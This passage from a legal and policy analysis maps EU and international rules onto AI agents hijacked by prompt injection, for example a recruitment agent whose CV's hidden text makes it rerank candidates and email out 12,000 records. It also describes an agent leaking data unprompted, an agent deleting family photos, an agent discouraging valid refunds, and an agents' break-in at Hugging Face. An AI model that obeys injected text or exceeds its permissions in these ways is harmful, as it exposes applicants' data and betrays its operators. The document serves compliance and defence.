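A better test is whether an attacker can use the weakness to do harm in the particular product. The recruitment agent has a known exploitable vulnerability if hidden text can make it email out its database, nothing blocks this, and the manufacturer knows about it. If the agent can read only one CV and cannot send email, an attacker may be unable to steal anything through the same model weakness. The weakness could still allow a false ranking, which the manufacturer would have to assess separately.

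Past fixes support this reading. Willison found that companies promptly fixed almost all the products on his list, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, without having to make the model immune. A manufacturer could do the same before sale, and would have no good reason to leave a reported route open. But until a court or the Commission settles the question, a manufacturer cannot be sure that a market surveillance authority will accept the narrower reading.

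### Organisations covered by NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 applies to organisations that provide important services, whether or not they sell technology. Larger organisations in the most critical sectors are classed as "essential", and most others covered by the law as "important". Both must manage risks to the systems they use for their operations, so an electricity company's duty covers an AI agent it uses for recruitment as well as one that helps run the grid. Authorities supervise essential organisations more closely and can impose larger fines on them.

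Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires measures in ten areas, including access control, incident handling, business continuity and supply chain security. A hospital using an agent to book appointments would need to list the agent's accounts, limit their access and have another way to take bookings if it stopped the agent. It would also have to consider the supplier's security practices and any weaknesses specific to that supplier, and should ask the supplier to tell it when the underlying model changes.

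Under NIS2, senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and national law can hold them liable for breaches. They could not simply let a technical team decide whether to connect an agent to patient records. But NIS2 does not specify an attack test or prohibit any type of agent.

DORA is more detailed and applies to financial firms such as banks, insurers and payment companies. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments. A bank that used a similar agent would have to record the systems it depends on, limit access to what approved activities require, detect unusual behaviour and test its defences. The access rule is close to least privilege, so an invoice agent that can also change suppliers' bank details would be hard to justify unless its task requires that access.

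The bank remains fully responsible when it buys the agent from a supplier. The contract must include terms such as data protection, help during incidents and the right to terminate. If the agent supports a critical function, the bank also needs the right to inspect the supplier and an exit plan. A bank that uses one company's model for payments, fraud checks and customer service should consider what would happen if all three failed together.

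Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European regulators can directly supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 was primarily an AI model developer. DORA therefore affects most model developers through the contracts that banks ask them to sign.

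### Compensation when a hijacked agent causes damage

The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It treats software as a product, and a recital includes AI systems and software supplied as an online service. The directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. The older directive continues to govern products placed on the market by 9 December 2026.

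Suppose a family's home agent reads a malicious web page and deletes their photographs. If a defect in the agent also caused the loss, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because an attacker contributed. To decide whether the agent was defective, a court would consider the safety that people are entitled to expect, including relevant cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the agent, but that argument would be weak because researchers have publicly discussed this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, since 2022.

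Proving a defect in an agent could be difficult, especially if the manufacturer holds the logs. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

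The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose hijacked agent sends money to a criminal would need to rely on its contract or other national law. Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss do not create liability on their own, so the directive would not help an applicant who missed out on a job because of a false ranking or whose CV leaked. The applicant might instead claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for both financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation.

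### Harm from an agent that works as designed

Cybersecurity law protects systems and data from compromise, but it does not require an agent's goal to be fair or its decisions to be good. For example, a retailer might instruct its customer service agent to minimise refunds, and the agent might learn that asking for more documents makes many people give up. The agent would be using only permitted tools and data, with no attacker and no security failure.

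| Event | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 or DORA, if the organisation is covered | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent send out customers' records | Covered | Covered if the agent is a product under the Act | Covered | Loss of privacy alone does not qualify |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes customers' family photos | Covered as an accidental loss of personal data | Doubtful without an attacker or security flaw | Covered as a loss of data | Covered if a defect caused the loss |
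| An agent discourages valid refund claims, as its instructions intended | Partly, through rules on fair processing | Not covered | Not covered | Financial loss alone does not qualify |

NIS2, DORA and the GDPR can all apply when data is lost, whatever the cause, so they can cover some mistakes as well as attacks, including the accidental deletion. In the refund case, nothing has been compromised, so customers would have to rely mainly on consumer and contract law. Their claims would then depend on whether the retailer treated them unlawfully, regardless of how securely its agent worked.

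The GDPR covers more than the cybersecurity laws because it also requires fairness, accuracy and a lawful purpose. An applicant ranked unfairly by an agent would have grounds to challenge the ranking even if nobody had attacked the agent. But the GDPR does not apply when individuals process data for purely personal or household purposes, which is how many people use personal agents. If such an agent takes a stranger's place in a queue, the stranger may have a claim against the business whose website allowed it, but the GDPR may impose no duty on the agent's user.

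## Where the frameworks overlap and where they conflict

One hijacked agent can fall under most of these frameworks at once. Suppose a large public hospital in the EU buys the recruitment agent from a software firm and installs it on its own computers. Hidden text in a CV makes the agent rank that candidate first and email 12,000 applicants' records to a stranger. The hospital is the deployer under the AI Act, the controller under the GDPR and an essential organisation under NIS2. The software firm is the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the employer were a bank, DORA would apply instead of most of NIS2.

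### The hijacked recruitment agent under each framework

In OWASP's terms, a goal hijack (ASI01) led to tool misuse (ASI02). The NIST framework directs attention to the hospital's earlier decisions, such as whether it mapped the route from a CV to the mail system. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would expect the hospital to record the leak, find the cause and correct it, but the hospital would not normally lose its certificate over the leak alone. The Five Eyes agencies advise against giving an agent such a sensitive job. Under Singapore's framework, a recruiter would have had to approve the email before the agent sent it.

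The leak does not automatically put anyone in breach of EU law. Under the GDPR, the hospital would have to justify using an account that could read 12,000 records to fill one post. A NIS2 authority could also examine how the hospital chose its supplier. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the firm would have to explain why a stranger's text could make its product send out data. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the firm would also have to justify how well the agent resists manipulation.

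An applicant who lost the top place has little recourse under the cybersecurity laws. Under the AI Act, they could complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) and, if the hospital rejects them, ask it to explain the agent's role in the decision (Article 86). The GDPR gives them a separate right to challenge the decision if no person was meaningfully involved.

### Six controls compared

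The two tables cover the frameworks that apply to the hospital or the software firm, so they leave out the rules for model developers. An asterisk means the framework covers the subject, such as security or oversight, without naming the control. "Absent" means the framework contains at most a general duty or recommendation to manage risk.

| Control | OWASP agentic list | NIST AI framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Five Eyes guidance | Singapore's framework |
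|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited tool access | Recommended (ASI02, ASI03) | Absent | Absent | Recommended (privilege) | Recommended (part 1) |
| Separation of trusted from untrusted content | Recommended* (ASI01) | Absent | Absent | Recommended* (prompt injection) | Recommended* (part 1) |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Recommended (ASI02) | Recommended* (Map 3.5) | Recommended* (A.9) | Recommended (high-impact actions) | Recommended (part 2) |
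| Log of each action | Recommended (ASI02) | Recommended* (Measure 2.4) | Recommended* (A.6.2.8) | Recommended* (accountability) | Recommended (part 2) |
| Adversarial testing | Recommended (ASI01) | Recommended* (Measure 2.7) | Recommended* (A.6.2.4) | Recommended* (evaluation) | Recommended (parts 2 and 3) |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Recommended (Manage 4.3) | Recommended (A.8.4) | Recommended* (response plans) | Recommended* (part 2) |

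Because the Five Eyes agencies do not number their recommendations, that column gives the subject of each one instead. The ISO/IEC 42001 controls count as recommended because an organisation can leave them out if it justifies doing so.

| Control | AI Act (high-risk) | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited tool access | Required* (Arts. 9(5), 15(5)) | Required for personal data (Art. 25(2)) | Required* (Annex I, Part I(2)(d), (j)) | Required (Art. 21(2)(i)) | Required (Art. 9(4)(c)) |
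| Separation of trusted from untrusted content | Required* (Art. 15(5)) | Required* (Art. 32) | Required* (Annex I, Part I(2)(f)) | Required* (Art. 21(2)(e)) | Required* (Art. 9(2)) |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Required* (Art. 14(4)) | Required* for significant decisions (Art. 22) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Log of each action | Required* (Arts. 12, 26(6)) | Required* (Arts. 5(2), 32) | Required* (Annex I, Part I(2)(l)) | Required* (Art. 21(2)(b)) | Required* (Art. 10) |
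| Adversarial testing | Required* (Arts. 9(6)–(8), 15(5)) | Required* (Art. 32(1)(d)) | Required* (Annex I, Part II(3)) | Required* (Art. 21(2)(f)) | Required (Arts. 24–25) |
| Incident reporting | Required (Art. 73) | Required (Arts. 33–34) | Required (Art. 14) | Required (Art. 23) | Required (Art. 19) |

Limited access has the broadest firm support in law, apart from incident reporting. Separating trusted from untrusted content addresses the cause of prompt injection most directly, but it is the only one of the six controls that no framework in either table names outright. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, since it requires manufacturers to protect "commands" against manipulation that the user has not authorised. The legislators probably had conventional software in mind, but a CV that redirects a recruiter's request fits the wording well.

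None of the five laws requires a log of every action. The three cybersecurity laws do not require prior approval, so a bank could satisfy DORA's access and testing rules and still let its agent reject applicants without review.

### When compliance with one law counts under another

Meeting one framework's requirements legally satisfies another's only if legislation provides for it. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that meets harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. Authorities can still rebut that presumption with evidence, for example by showing that instructions hidden in a CV can hijack a recruitment agent.

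The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers. Nannini and colleagues list separate draft standards for risk management, for logging and human oversight, for accuracy and robustness, and for cybersecurity, among other subjects. A firm that followed only the cybersecurity standard would not be presumed to meet human oversight requirements, such as a recruiter being able to stop its agent.

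The Omnibus, in force as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in its Annex I. These standards will not help the recruitment firm, because Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices but not the Cyber Resilience Act. A recital also confirms that the AI Act's codes of practice, including the one for model developers, give no presumption of conformity.

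Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act could help the firm more, and the Omnibus has added a matching provision to the AI Act as Article 42(3). A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

- The product meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
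- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition requires the firm to address hijacking in its Cyber Resilience Act file, which has to show that the agent can withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour. The provision saves the firm from proving this twice, but the firm still has to run the attack tests.

Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's guide, presents compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act as compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. That is too broad, because it does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, or the human oversight and logging requirements in other articles. An agent that resists every attack but ranks candidates badly would still fail Article 15. Compliance with the AI Act also does not count as compliance with the Cyber Resilience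 Act, and a firm that sells its agent purely as a browser service generally cannot rely on the rule at all. Even for installed software, the dates are slightly misaligned, because the AI Act's requirements for recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act.

Where a law for a particular sector has requirements at least equivalent to those in NIS2, that law's requirements apply instead. DORA is such a law for financial firms, so a bank follows DORA's rules on risk management and reporting rather than the corresponding rules in NIS2.

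This precedence does not extend to the bank's suppliers, some of which may have their own duties under NIS2. It also does not displace the GDPR or the AI Act. Article 26(5) of the AI Act makes a narrower allowance for banks, which meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

### Why certificates and mapping tables carry less weight

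An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard for that purpose. The two also differ in scope, since the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system.

An authority can still consider the firm's records behind the certificate as evidence under Articles 9 and 15 if they include an attack test, the changes that followed and the results of a second test. Their value does not depend on an audit, although an audit makes it less likely that the firm wrote them after the event.

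Mapping tables match the controls in one framework to those in another. For example, the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA match PR.AA-05, an access control outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, to the recommendation to limit an agent's access. A company that already has evidence for PR.AA-05 can check that evidence first. But the evidence may cover only employees' accounts, in which case it does not show what the agent can reach.

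A table can also make a partial match look complete. Mishcon de Reya cites a mapping by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which the information security controls standard ISO/IEC 27002 covers six of 13 requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. ENISA found no single international standard that covers all the requirements. ISO/IEC 27090, which deals with threats to AI systems, including prompt injection, was still a draft in June 2026.

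A mapping would give a legal advantage only if legislation provided for it. Otherwise it is its author's opinion that two controls are similar. Harmonised standards could eventually replace some of this mapping work, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, those for the Cyber Resilience Act are also late and manufacturers are preparing from drafts.

### Reporting deadlines for one data leak

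The hospital and the firm may each have to report the leak, to different authorities and by different deadlines. Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 6 March 2028, when all five laws will apply, the hospital confirms that its agent has emailed out the records and immediately tells the firm. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the firm finds that an attacker exploited a weakness in its product. The table applies the rules as they stood in December 2026.

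| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadlines in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The hospital, to the data protection authority | The hospital becomes aware of the breach | 9 March, 09:00 |
| NIS2 | The hospital, to the national incident response team or authority | The hospital becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning by 7 March, 09:00; notification by 9 March, 09:00; final report within a month of the notification |
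| DORA, if the employer is a bank | The bank, to its financial supervisor | The bank becomes aware of the incident and classifies it as major, here at noon on 6 March | First notice by 6 March, 16:00; intermediate report within 72 hours of that notice; final report within a month of the intermediate report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The firm, through ENISA's reporting platform | The firm becomes aware that someone is exploiting a vulnerability | Early warning by 8 March, 10:00; notification by 10 March, 10:00; final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
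| AI Act | The firm, to the market surveillance authority | The firm establishes a likely link between the agent and the harm; the outer limit runs from when the firm or the hospital became aware | Immediately, and by 21 March at the latest |

A bank has the shortest deadline, as it must send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Classification may be difficult because the detailed rules under DORA give particular weight to malicious, unauthorised access that may cause data loss, and the agent was authorised to open the database. But the applicant was not, so a bank should probably treat the hijacking as unauthorised access.

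The reporting thresholds also differ. The GDPR requires a report unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and if the risk is high, the hospital must also tell the applicants without undue delay. NIS2 requires a report only if the incident is significant, for example because it could cause other people considerable damage. The loss of 12,000 CVs could well meet that test even though the hospital's medical services continued normally.

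According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on manufacturers' reporting duties, a severe security incident has the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines as an exploited vulnerability. For an incident, the manufacturer then has a month to submit the final report.

The AI Act's 15-day limit shrinks to two days if the leak counts as a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. A hospital that recruits across Europe could cause one. The limit can run from the moment the hospital becomes aware of the leak, so any delay in telling the firm leaves the firm less time. Under draft guidance that the Commission opened for comment in 2025, a deployer must tell the provider "immediately", which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports means within 24 hours.

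The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 73, which contains this duty, so in practice the duty should start for the recruitment agent in December 2027. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it.

The draft would reduce some double reporting. According to the law firm Jones Walker, high-risk systems already subject to equivalent duties, such as those in NIS2 or DORA, generally need AI Act reports only for violations of fundamental rights. Companies would probably still have to report this leak under the AI Act, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

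If the same company developed both the agent and its underlying model, the report generally goes to the Commission's AI Office, which forwards it to the national authority. The Omnibus introduced this arrangement in Article 75(1a).

Reporting can also interfere with repair. Taylor Wessing notes that until a provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the hospital needs to stop the leak immediately. It can cut the agent's network access and cancel its credentials without changing the model, the prompts or the memory. The provider should then copy the system's state before installing a fix.

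### The proposed single reporting point

The EU has not adopted a single reporting point for all five laws. ENISA's platform, which was due to open when manufacturers' reporting duties began in September 2026, lets a manufacturer report once to the relevant national response teams, but only under the Cyber Resilience Act.

A separate Digital Omnibus proposal, dealing mainly with data and cybersecurity law, would create one entry point for reporting incidents under six sets of rules, with the slogan "report once, share many". Taylor Wessing lists NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act among them. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the proposal leaves out AI incidents. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked legislators to add them. Without that change, the software firm would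 still have to report the leak separately under the AI Act.

Companies would report incidents through a single entry point, but the deadlines would still differ by law. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal keeps NIS2's thresholds, deadlines and recipients. The proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours. A company would fill in fewer forms but still have to work out which law its incident falls under.

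Six governments, including those of France and Germany, considered the entry point an inadequate answer to inconsistent rules. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), they proposed instead to harmonise the notifications themselves and give companies a place to find information. Harmonisation would address most of the difficulty in the hospital's case, which comes from different triggers and definitions.

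The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. According to Slaughter and May, the proposed entry point would start at least 18 months after approval, and the Commission could add six months. Even if the proposal were approved in January 2027, the entry point could not open before July 2028, too late for the leak in the example.

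### Full logs and data minimisation

An investigator would want every CV, prompt and tool result the agent processed. The GDPR requires the hospital to keep no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than necessary. These aims conflict most sharply over the CV that caused the leak, because deleting it also deletes the hidden text.

The legal conflict over log retention is narrower than it seems. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep high-risk systems' logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. The Omnibus reaffirms that, with limited exceptions, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The Act also does not require a full copy of every text, so the hospital needs its own justification for storing more than the Act requires.

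One solution is to keep two records, similar to the separate logs that the Spanish data protection authority suggests. The ordinary log would hold the time, the account, the tool, a reference to the CV and a digital fingerprint of its contents. A restricted store would hold the full text for a shorter period, which staff would extend only after a suspected incident. The fingerprint alone would not be enough because it can show whether someone changed a CV but cannot be used to recover the hidden instruction.

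The hospital still has to choose the length of the shorter period. If it deletes texts after 30 days and discovers a false ranking after 60, it may never find the cause, but keeping every text for a year could let a second hijacking expose far more data. The retention period should reflect how long such incidents usually take to discover, which the hospital can estimate from complaints and test attacks.

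The Cyber Resilience Act creates a smaller difficulty because it requires the product to let the user opt out of security recording. If the opt-out switched off the whole log, the hospital could lose records it must keep under the AI Act. The firm could avoid this by separating optional security data from the log that the AI Act requires.

### Low-risk tasks and high-risk uses

The Five Eyes advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks appears to conflict with the AI Act, which allows recruitment agents under certain conditions. The hospital could satisfy both by not using an agent, since the Act doesn't require one. If it uses one, it goes against the Five Eyes advice, but this isn't illegal because the advice is voluntary.

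The two documents also use "risk" differently, since the AI Act classifies an agent by its purpose and the Five Eyes agencies by the harm its actions could do. An agent that scores CVs for a hospital one at a time, with no email or database access, poses little danger to the hospital's network but is high-risk under the Act. An agent that administers a company's file servers could destroy everything on them without being high-risk under the Act.

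After a leak, an authority deciding whether the hospital's security was appropriate could still use the guidance as evidence that the danger was well known. No EU agency helped write the guidance, but a European authority is free to consider it. The hospital would be in a stronger position if it had recorded why it used an agent and which permissions it had removed.

### Whether a hijacking counts as an incident

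The same event can count as an incident under one framework but not another, mainly because some definitions depend on the cause and others on the effect. The table shows how the frameworks would most likely classify three events.

| Definition | Hidden text makes the agent leak the database | The agent leaks it unprompted, against policy | Hidden text changes only the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
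| US control incident | No | Yes | No |
| GDPR personal data breach | Yes | Yes | Arguable, as an unlawful alteration |
| NIS2 significant incident | Yes, if the damage could be considerable | Yes, on the same condition | Unlikely |
| Actively exploited vulnerability, Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | No, because there is no attacker | Arguably yes |
| AI Act serious incident | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights law | Probably, for the same reason | Unlikely for one undeserved interview |

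A company that used only the American definition would not count the hijacked agent's leak, even though it might have to report the leak under four EU laws. If it looked only for exploited vulnerabilities, it would miss the agent that acted unprompted. Its internal register should therefore include any harmful action by an agent, whatever the cause. Staff can then apply each legal definition separately.

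The false ranking matters a great deal to the candidates, but it might not have to be reported unless it discriminates or forms part of a pattern. The weakness behind it may still be reportable under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a weakness can be actively exploited without any loss of data.

Definitions based on effects have their own limits. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. A near miss, which the American practices cover, can reveal the same weakness as a serious incident.

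### Evidence that one file can hold

Much of the evidence can serve several frameworks. The hospital and the firm could build a common file around the following records:

- an inventory of the agent's tools, accounts, data flows and suppliers
- the permissions of each account, with proof that forbidden actions fail
- attack tests, including the number of attempts, the attacker's ability to adapt and the version of the agent
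- tool-call logs, approval decisions and the results of planted test requests
- a timeline of each incident, showing when each organisation learned what

The inventory should come first, as Mishcon de Reya also advises, because it determines which laws apply. A single entry showing that the agent can email applicants' data outside the hospital is relevant to the GDPR, NIS2 and the AI Act.

The law explicitly allows some reuse. As a public body, the hospital must assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27 of the AI Act, and the Omnibus lets it copy or cross-reference relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment. A private company using the same agent would usually not need the fundamental rights assessment.

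The evidence has to be judged separately for each framework and each organisation. An attack success rate of 1% might be acceptable under the hospital's own security policy but too high under the GDPR if each successful attack could expose thousands of people's data. The firm's declaration of conformity covers the product it sold, so it isn't evidence that the hospital chose a suitable database account. Nor can the firm use the hospital's test to show that the product is safe for other customers.

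The hospital also needs to limit access to the file. An ISO auditor checking whether the hospital corrects its mistakes rarely needs applicants' full CVs, but an investigator tracing the hidden text might. The notifications must remain separate because each authority asks about a different harm, but they should all use the same timeline. If the hospital gives two authorities different times of discovery, it might have to explain why one of its reports was late.
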